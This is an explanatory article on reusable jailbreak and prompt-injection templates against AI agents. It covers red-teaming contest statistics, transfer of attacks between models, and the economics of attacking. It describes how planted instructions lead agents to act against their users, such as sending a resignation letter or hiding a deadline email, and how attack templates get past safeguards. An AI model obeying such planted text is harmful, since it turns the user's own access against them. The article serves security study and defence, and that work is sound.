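# Reusable attack templates and the economics of sharing exploits against AI agents

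## What an attack template is

In AI security, an attack template is an attack that stays the same from one use to the next except for the target or task named in it. These attacks are aimed at systems built on language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and other people look for wordings that get past the refusal. Finding one can take a lot of effort. But if the wording still works after a small substitution, the finder can reuse it on the next target, and so can anyone they give or sell it to.

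Ordinary software has had the same problem for decades. Someone who learns to break into one copy of a program can usually break into every other copy that lacks the fix, so people trade this knowledge. With language models, the attack they trade can be a few lines of plain language. Such attacks matter more than they did when models only produced text, because many models now send email, edit code and buy things.

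### Agents and the text they read

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes agents similarly but says the term has no settled definition. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines the term more broadly, to include any program that takes in information and pursues a goal set from outside, whether or not it contains a language model.

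*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers three kinds of agent. Some call specialised tools, for instance to manage a shop's orders or control the devices in a house. Coding agents run commands and change files in a software project. Computer-use agents look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, much as a person would.

All of these agents have to read text by people their user has never met, because an agent that read only its user's words would be safe from strangers' instructions but not very useful. An agent asked to summarize unread email, for example, has to read whatever anyone has sent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns the company's browser agent, lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and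 arbitrary webpages among the places where an agent may encounter a stranger's instructions.

A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next, one word or word fragment at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equivalent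 fix, because they do not separate instructions from data internally. The article calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds powers that its user gave it, and an outsider can get it to use them.

### Who attacks whom

People use the same vocabulary for two quite different situations.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as writing code for a break-in. The user is the attacker, so warning them is pointless. The harm falls on somebody outside the conversation, perhaps the owner of a computer that the user then attacks. That person has no control over the model and can only make the computer harder to break into. Most of the defence therefore falls to the developer, who can train the model to refuse, check its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A company that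 offers the model inside its own product can do some of this too.

In the other situation, the user has done nothing wrong. A third party hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out with the user's access. This is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into handing over a password, except that here the attacker tricks the agent. In a demonstration that OpenAI published in December 2025, a user with a planted email in their inbox asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive.

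That user would have found out soon, but many users would not, and Dziemian and colleagues designed their tests around such cases. In one scenario, an agent sorting a user's email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Nothing looks wrong to the user, who misses the deadline. A log of the agent's actions may well record what happened, but few people read these long logs.

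More people can defend against indirect injection than against jailbreaks, because the user and the company running the agent both want to stop the attack. The developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions in outside material. The company can restrict what the agent can access. The user can leave the agent logged out of sites it does not need, give it a narrow task, and read the confirmation request before approving a payment. Frontier Model Forum reports a rule of thumb from practitioners that the danger of losing private data rises sharply when one agent can read private data, read text from untrusted sources, and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack on the inbox, even if the model is just as easy to fool. But an email agent is less useful if it cannot open mail from strangers or cannot send mail, and confirmation requests offer less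 protection because people click through them.

An attack can work even if criminals rarely use it. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale, though it expected them to put time and money into it.

The term "prompt injection" is used in two ways. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined it in 2022, complained in March 2024 that people were using it to mean jailbreaking, which he considers a different thing (Willison, 2024). The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his distinction: an injection requires a developer's trusted text to be combined with someone else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the model's own safety training. Much of the industry now uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any instructions that lead an agent to break its rules. The injection is "direct" if the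 user types the instructions and "indirect" if a third party plants them. On this definition, a customer who talks a shop's agent into an unauthorised refund has carried out a direct injection.

These distinctions don't depend on an attack's wording. Vassilev and colleagues observe that people who plant instructions for an agent can borrow jailbreaking techniques, so the same fixed text could appear in both kinds of attack. To tell who is harmed and who can help, one has to know who put the text there.

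### Vulnerability, exploit, patch, classifier

These words come from ordinary computer security, and not all of them fit language models well.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules. The definition in *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles reports of software flaws, also covers unwritten rules. This is useful here because hardly anyone writes down a rule that an email program must not send a resignation letter on its owner's behalf.

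An exploit is whatever puts a vulnerability to use. CERT/CC defines it as software, which would rule out a paragraph of English. An NCSC glossary (2018) defines it as "software or data", which fits better because a paragraph of English can work as either one for a language model.

A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability or reduces it. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes include both kinds. Separating commands from data, for example, permanently removes SQL injection from a website. If David C is right, developers of language models will mostly have to rely on patches that stop particular attacks or make them fail more often, while the underlying weakness remains.

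A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Developers can update classifiers quickly when a new attack appears, so they are the closest thing to an emergency patch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in nearly every attempt. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool classifiers too, and that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

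### The fixed part and the blank

An attack template is reusable text with a fixed part that gets past the model's rules and a changeable part that names the target or task, such as whose account or which file to use and what the agent should do with it. The fixed part takes effort to write, but after that anyone can fill in the rest in a few seconds without knowing why the wording works.

A text with a blank in it is an attack template only if the attack still works when the blank is filled in different ways, and only testing can show that. It does not have to work every time or for every task. Some templates may suit a single kind of request, while others work for many. The broadest are what Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Dziemian and colleagues identified some templates among the thousands of successful attacks that people submitted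 to a public competition.

So filling in an attack template's blank must require information but no particular skill, and the fixed part must still work afterwards. Four borderline cases show what qualifies.

A one-off trick is not an attack template, because it depends on a peculiarity of one task and fails when that changes. Similarly, a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode, gives a technique zero for breadth if it works on only a single software vulnerability. Such a technique can still do serious harm once. Calling a trick "one-off" is often a guess, because nobody can tell whether it would work on a second task until someone tries it.

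**A general idea that someone must rewrite each time** does not count either. Someone who follows the advice "Be firm but polite" when sending an overdue notice still has to write the notice. Anthropic's scale scores how hard a technique is to obtain separately from how much work remains for an attacker who already has the "recipe". A template leaves hardly any work, while an idea leaves most of it and requires an attacker with some skill. The line is blurry, since many attacks need slight rewording for each new target. A reasonable test is that text is a template if someone who doesn't understand why it works can still adapt it. The difference also matters to defenders. David C advises against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. Such a filter may stop a template that people copy word for word, but it will do little against the idea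 behind it.

**A program that generates attacks** is harder to place, because it is plainly reusable. OpenAI built one to test its browser agent. It is a language model that proposes an attack, receives a simulated record of how the agent would respond, and revises the attack several times before settling on a final version. But what gets reused there is the program. Each attack is a new text that costs new computation, much as a clerk who composes every letter afresh is not a form letter, however fast the clerk works. Such a program is better thought of as a way of finding attacks, and some of what it finds may turn out to be templates. The two also call for different responses. A patch that stops a template stops every copy of it, whereas a patch that stops a generator's latest product leaves the generator free to look for another. Nor does a generator necessarily keep its value when it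 changes hands. OpenAI's version learned from records of the agent's reasoning that the company does not show to outsiders. (A program that merely pastes names into a fixed text is another matter. That is a template with a mail merge attached, and it counts.)

**An attack that works on only one model** still counts as a template, because anyone can fill in the blank with a new target or task and reuse it against the many users of a popular model. Success on a model other than the one an attack was made for is called transfer, and a template may or may not have this property. Dziemian and colleagues found 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but did not transfer to any of the closed models in the competition. When a template does transfer, several developers have the same problem to fix instead of just one, and some of them may not know about it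 yet.

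## When one attack works on many targets

An attack template can keep working when the attacker gives it a new task, such as deleting a file instead of forwarding an email, when the attacker tries it on another company's model, or when the developer replaces the model with a newer one. A template that works after one of these changes may fail after the others. For example, it might work for dozens of tasks on one model but fail on every other model, or work on ten current models but on none of their successors.

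To measure reuse across tasks, researchers count the tasks on which a template succeeds when only the request in its blank changes. They can run one template with a long list of requests, or search a collection of successful attacks for near-copies that had different goals. The search takes little effort, but it finds only the reuse that somebody tried. To measure reuse across models, researchers take attacks that succeeded against one model (the source), send them unchanged to another (the target), and report the percentage that succeed. To measure reuse over time, they run a fixed set of attacks against each new release.

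### Two public competitions

Much of the public evidence about agents comes from two contests that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran on its website. Participants attacked anonymous models in simulated settings and got immediate feedback.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier contest, which ran for a month from March 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or roughly one in thirty, got the agent to break one of its stated rules. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain someone else's record. Every model repeatedly committed every kind of violation the organisers tested. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct injection.

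The later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, allowed only indirect injection, and most of its scenarios added the requirement that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack. In total, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results by model cover 37 scenarios, since the other four belonged to a pilot round. Attacks succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

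These percentages combine beginners' failed experiments with experts' finished work, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A success rate of 0.5% means that people tried about 200 things for each one that worked. An attack that worked may well keep working, so the rate doesn't measure how reliable a good template is.

### Reuse across tasks

To find templates, Zou and colleagues searched the successful attacks that consisted of a single message. They used a small language model to convert each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning got similar lists. They linked two attacks if the attacks had different goals and their lists had a similarity above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks connected by these links, directly or through other attacks, formed a group. Each group therefore contains at least two attacks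 that used the same or nearly the same text to achieve different goals.

Zou and colleagues describe a template with a blank for the harmful request. Sent as a single message with no follow-up, it worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. But they picked this template to illustrate how far reuse can go, and they write that most attacks were "highly tailored" to one behaviour and one model.

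Dziemian and colleagues repeated the search on the 2026 attacks with a looser threshold of 0.8 and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios.

| Scenarios covered | Models covered | Attacks in the group | People who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The largest group, which used one person's template, succeeded in 21 scenarios (about half) and against nine models (most of them). That makes 189 possible pairs of scenario and model, and the group's 63 successes cover at most a third of them. These figures don't show whether the template failed on the remaining pairs or its owner never tried it on them.

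Four different people, each working alone, wrote the four groups that covered the most scenarios. If one of those templates had spread during the contest, its group would also contain near-copies from other participants. None does, perhaps because the participants were rivals. The group with nine contributors covered only three scenarios. The most likely explanation for its many contributors is that several people already knew the same trick, a possibility Dziemian and colleagues mention.

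The five groups together hold 117 attacks, just over 1% of the contest's successful attacks. This fits what Zou and colleagues found about tailoring, but it probably understates how many of the attacks were templates, because a general text that someone used to break only one scenario would not appear in any group. The method can also overcount, because a chain of links may join two attacks that are not very similar. The average similarity is 0.829 within the second group and 0.920 within the largest, so the largest is the more convincing example of a single template.

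A few templates can still produce many successful attacks in a short time. For most models in the 2026 contest, successes rose fairly steadily with the number of attempts. Against two open models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes jumped at about the time participants discovered templates that worked broadly.

### Reuse across models

After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues tested attacks that had succeeded against one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on many others. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou put the transfer rate at 15 to 50%, depending on the model. The team also assembled a set of 4,700 attacks and tried it on 19 models, including two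 that had not been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten tries, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,679 successful attacks from 2026, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack against all 13 models and two extra ones, skipping only attacks that needed image support on models without it. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Overall success was much higher than in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. The success rate was 53% against the weakest target and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

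| Model the attacks had first beaten | Attacks in the set | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks transfer easily from strong models to weak ones but rarely in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack must exploit a fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks, which stronger models have learned to resist. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same one-way pattern.

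The inference is plausible, but the matrix does not rule out another explanation. Opus 4.5 gave way in only about a third of the scenarios, and these may be ones in which any agent is easy to fool. The 276 attacks on Qwen, with at most nine per scenario, must come from at least 31 scenarios, including some hard ones. Separating strong attacks from easy scenarios would require comparing attacks within the same scenario. The Opus sample is also so small, at 44 attacks, that a single attack moves its row by more than two percentage points.

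Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may inflate the transfer rates. The "source" in the matrix is the model where a success was recorded, but the attack may have been used on several easier models first. If participants mostly tried Opus 4.5 with texts that had already beaten every other model, its row would show high transfer rates for that reason alone.

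Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model they had first worked on. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked a second time. The team ran each attack only once per target, so some of the apparent failures to transfer must be due to chance. The 44–81% in the top row looks even higher given that attacks don't reliably succeed again even on the original model.

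Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's news article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have reached about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The shortfall suggests that some targets can be broken in a few attempts while others resist even after many.

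### Why attacks transfer

Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, on overlapping text, to follow instructions and refuse some of them, so the models probably fail in some of the same ways. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the broadest templates exploit weaknesses in how models learn to follow instructions, but they could not check this because the models in the contest were closed.

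Open models allow a more direct test because anyone can examine their internal workings. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). These were chat models and the attacks were jailbreaks, so the findings apply to agents only by analogy. The team combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The team defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of the ten scores, and counted it as successful on a target if the highest of the ten was at least 0.5.

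They also needed a measure of how alike two models are inside. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called representations, from which it works out what to write. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded one such list for each. Then, within each model, they found the 100 other prompts whose representations lay closest to a given prompt's. Two models are similar if they agree on which prompts are neighbours. The score is the number of neighbour pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

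similarity = pairs in both ÷ pairs in either

For example, if two models typically shared 40 of a prompt's 100 neighbours, the score would be 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusal training out of the comparison, so a high score reflects how the models represent ordinary language.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer, so transfer does not require similarity. The relationship was much tighter among models of 14 billion parameters or more. Something else that similar models share might explain this correlation, so the team also changed the similarity directly. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. This is good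 evidence that shared representations help cause transfer.

If that is right, attacks should transfer better within a family of models than between families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks on agents using text that a program had tuned on a small Qwen model. The attacks succeeded 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks tuned for many tasks were weaker on the original model than those tuned for one task (47.5% against 61.3%), but they transferred better to the larger Qwen model (36.0% against 24.7%). The low success rates outside the Qwen family also suggest that machine-tuned text can depend more on the quirks of one family than the contestants' best attacks did.

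However, shared training does not make two models fail identically. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models with the same design and the same kind of safety training. It measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past each model, then how closely those rates agreed between models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two copies of one base model that differed only in the order of their later training scored 0.984. Agreement fell to 0.811 when the initial training was repeated on the same text with different random starting settings and a different reading order. Changing the text as well lowered it only a little more, to 0.779.

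The prompts that most often broke one model broke another model trained on the same text only about 7% less often. But when the initial training was repeated, the best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. An attacker who moves to a similar model can expect a good template to remain useful, but probably not to remain the best one available. Likewise, the most damaging template a developer finds for one version of a model may not be the most damaging for the next. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether the pattern holds at that size.

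### Reuse over time

Old attacks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models of different ages, and success rates were generally lower on the newer ones, most clearly within a model family. Some small models also resisted better than large ones because they could not follow the complicated instructions well enough to do anything harmful, so a low success rate is not always a sign of good safety training.

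Dziemian and colleagues' set of attacks on agents succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks were chosen because they had beaten it, and none were chosen for beating the newer one. But this explains only part of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against the older model about 37% of the time. So over half of the attacks that would otherwise have carried over failed against the new release, though a substantial minority still worked.

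Attack success rates are lower still for later Claude models. In August 2026, TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported on a newer benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, with 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

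These improvements are real, and many templates saved in 2025 will probably fail on such models. But testing a model on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how it would fare against a new one. Anthropic dropped the benchmark that came out of the 2025 contest because its models almost never failed it any more, according to TechFeed. Some of the progress may also come from preparing for the test, since the organisers of the 2026 contest gave developers attacks on their own models. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences that had a reported attack success rate of 0% until somebody designed attacks specifically for them. For this reason, they plan to keep running new contests, ideally every quarter.

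A template can also stay useful after its best target is replaced, because users do not all move to the newest model at once. An attack that fails on Opus 5 may still work on a shopping assistant that runs an older or cheaper model. The one-way pattern in the transfer matrix makes this more likely for attacks that once beat a strong model.

### Outside the contests

Attackers in the 2026 contest saw the whole conversation up to the point of the attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, down to the details the agent had to enter. A stranger sending a malicious email usually would not know these things. This made templates easier to reuse, because the contest supplied the information needed to fill them in. Outside the contest, an attacker might first have to learn which tools a company's agent has or how it labels its messages, and do so again for each new victim. Dziemian and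 colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to act on the agent.

Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so the contest could not measure how often a filter would block a reused template. Most of the models ran without their extra reasoning step too. When the team tested Kimi K2 both ways, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

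Contestants could watch how the agent responded and adjust their next attempt. Real attackers often can't, but this difference seems to matter less than it might appear. In LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant, participants succeeded without seeing its replies, as Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports. One of the winners pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own accounts first. That is easy when anyone can sign up for the product, and a template perfected this way needs no feedback when it reaches the victim.

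The defender did much better in a live test in 2026. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Contestants had achieved a 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5, which would have meant about 30 leaks here. The difference is less surprising given that the 0.5% is an average over 37 scenarios, and attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeeded in 24 of them. Irarrázaval tested one assistant with one secret, on a newer model, with written rules against obeying emails. Willison takes the result as a sign that the developers' training is working, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

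## What reuse does to the cost of an attack

Finding an attack template takes most of the work, so later uses take much less effort than the first. Whether the attack is worth the trouble depends largely on how many times attackers can reuse it before it stops working.

### The break-even point

A simple model of this needs five quantities:

- F, the cost of discovering the template, including all the attempts that failed
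- N, the number of targets the attacker reaches before the developer fixes the weakness
- a, the cost of adapting the attack to one target and sending it
- p, the probability that it succeeds on a target
- v, what one success is worth to the attacker

Spread over N targets, discovery costs F/N for each. The attacker also pays a every time, and needs 1/p targets on average for one success, so:

cost per success = (F/N + a) ÷ p

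The attack pays if this comes to less than v. Rearranged, the condition is:

N × (pv − a) > F

The part in brackets is the average profit on one target once the template exists. The attacker needs enough targets for those profits to add up to more than F. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for attacks on ordinary software.

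In an indirect prompt injection, a target is another user whose agent might read the planted text. In a jailbreak, a target is another task the attacker wants the model to do. For jailbreaks, a is close to zero and v may be hard to express in money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a template costs $10,000 to discover and $1 to send to each target, that it works 5% of the time, and that each success brings in $50. If the attacker uses it on one target, the cost per success is about $200,000. With 1,000 targets it is $220, and with 10,000 it is $40. It stays above $20 however many targets there are, because the attacker must send the template to an average of 20 targets for each success. Before the discovery cost, the average profit per target is $1.50 (5% of $50, minus $1), so the attacker breaks even at about 6,700 targets.

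### What each defence changes

Developers and users can change any of these numbers, but some changes hurt the attacker much more than others.

| Change to the example | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | about 6,700 |
| Discovery costs $20,000 instead of $10,000 | about 13,300 |
| Each target costs $2 instead of $1 | 20,000 |
| The attack works 2.5% of the time instead of 5% | 40,000 |
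| Each success brings in $25 instead of $50 | 40,000 |
| The attack works 2% of the time | no number is enough |

Doubling the cost of discovery doubles the number of targets an attacker needs to break even, but halving the success rate multiplies that number by six. The attacker still pays $1 per target, so the average profit per target drops from $1.50 to 25 cents. At a success rate of 2%, that profit is zero, and the attacker can't recover the cost of discovery however often the attack is reused.

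Real changes in p can be large. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. In the invented example, a fivefold drop would reduce p to 1%, and every message would lose money.

However, this result depends on the $1 cost of sending the attack. If sending it costs one cent, as it might when the attacker mails everyone the same text, halving the success rate only raises the break-even point from about 4,000 targets to about 8,100. A lower success rate matters most for attacks that need some work for each victim, such as finding out which tools a company's agent has.

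Reducing the amount an attacker can steal has the same effect as reducing the success rate, because the two appear in the formula only as a product. A user can reduce that amount by keeping an agent logged out of the bank, and a company can do so by capping the refunds its agent can approve.

A faster fix doesn't change the break-even point, but it may stop the attacker from reaching it. If the attacker in the original example reaches 1,000 targets a day, the template pays for itself on the seventh day. A fix after five days leaves the attacker $2,500 short, while a fix after thirty days leaves a profit of $35,000. An attacker who expects the fix on day five will still keep going until then, because the $10,000 is already spent and each further target brings in another $1.50 on average. Expensive discovery therefore discourages people from looking for a template, but it doesn't stop someone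 who already has one from using it.

### Why most people escaped attack

In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied this kind of reasoning to the ordinary internet. He observed that most people neglect even basic security yet come to little harm. If a system is only as safe as its weakest point, everyone should get hacked every day. Herley suggests that the explanation for why they don't may be economic.

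Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks by how their costs grow. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked, whereas a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. "Every attack costs you something," Herley said of targeted attacks in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Scalable attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker has to get more from each victim by choosing richer ones. That works only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can identify them.

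In the formula, a targeted attacker has a high a. Suppose researching a victim by hand costs $200 and raises the success rate to 25%. Even with a free template, each success costs $800. Most people don't have $800 that a stranger can easily steal, and the attacker can't tell from outside who does.

Mass attackers also have trouble finding suitable victims. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that they lose money on people who yield nothing, and that the fraction of suitable victims they can profitably reach falls sharply as such victims become rarer. This applies to agents because someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't tell whether an agent will read it. If only one recipient in a hundred uses an agent, the 5% success rate in the example becomes 0.05%, and the average email earns 2.5 cents. A template becomes more profitable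 as more people let agents read their email, even if nobody improves it.

By 2016, Herley had turned this into a criticism of how security experts think. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he accepts that defending against every possible attack makes sense for high-security systems, but argues that it doesn't make sense for protecting two billion internet users from criminals who must make a profit. Many technically possible attacks never become common because they do not scale.

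An attacker must also decide when to replace a template that still works. Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams studied this decision for ordinary software in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (2017). They reasoned that developing a new exploit costs a lot, so mass attackers will keep using an old one while enough computers remain vulnerable to it. They predicted that such attackers would use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer those that are easy to exploit, and be slow to add new ones. Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers fitted these predictions.

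Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker can reach 10,000 targets and a fix has protected 2,000 of them. A new template that works on every target would cost $10,000 to discover but add only $3,000 in profit, from the 2,000 protected targets. The attacker does better to wait until the fix has protected about two thirds of the targets, when the added profit would cover the cost of discovery.

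Attackers who target AI agents may be less able to put off finding new attacks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it, or the safety classifier around it, for every user at once. An old template can then stop working against most of its targets within a day, and the attacker has to pay to find a new one or give up. Some companies that run their own copies of a model will update late or not at all, as some owners of ordinary software do.

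### When a language model does the tailoring

Herley assumes that tailoring an attack takes human labour. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove this limit. Until now, they write, an attacker could put a lot of effort into one valuable victim or do the same simple thing to millions, but almost never both. Ransomware took the second approach, encrypting every victim's files and demanding payment, even though many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect.

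The same economics protected obscure software. A program with 10,000 users costs less to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers concentrated on popular programs.

Carlini and colleagues ran several experiments to see how far language models change this, and recorded the cost. They searched half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or less than a dollar per employee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out, without help, that one employee was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or about $20 per employee.

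The researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, at a total cost of $270. The researchers checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious ones. Each real flaw cost about $14 to find, not counting the manual checking, and they still judged this too expensive for programs with so few users.

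Those figures date from May 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. The researchers also described language models as worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but that may no longer be true. In 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had matched Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, in the British government's tests of cyberattack skills.

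If a language model can research a victim for $2 instead of $200, the targeted attack in the earlier example costs $8 per success instead of $800. That makes it cheaper than the untailored mass attack, whose cost never falls below $20. Tailored attacks on ordinary people with little money could become worthwhile, so the claim that only mass attacks pay is much weaker than it was in 2013.

Templates remain useful even when tailoring is cheap. Cheap tailoring reduces a and may raise p and v, so the attacker earns more from each target and needs fewer targets to recover the cost of discovery. Cheaper discovery would matter more. If F fell from $10,000 to $100, the original example would break even at 67 targets, and most attackers could afford to find their own templates rather than obtain someone else's.

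### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

The best public estimates of F in dollars come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The work concerns users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, so its estimates do not directly apply to instructions that strangers plant for an agent.

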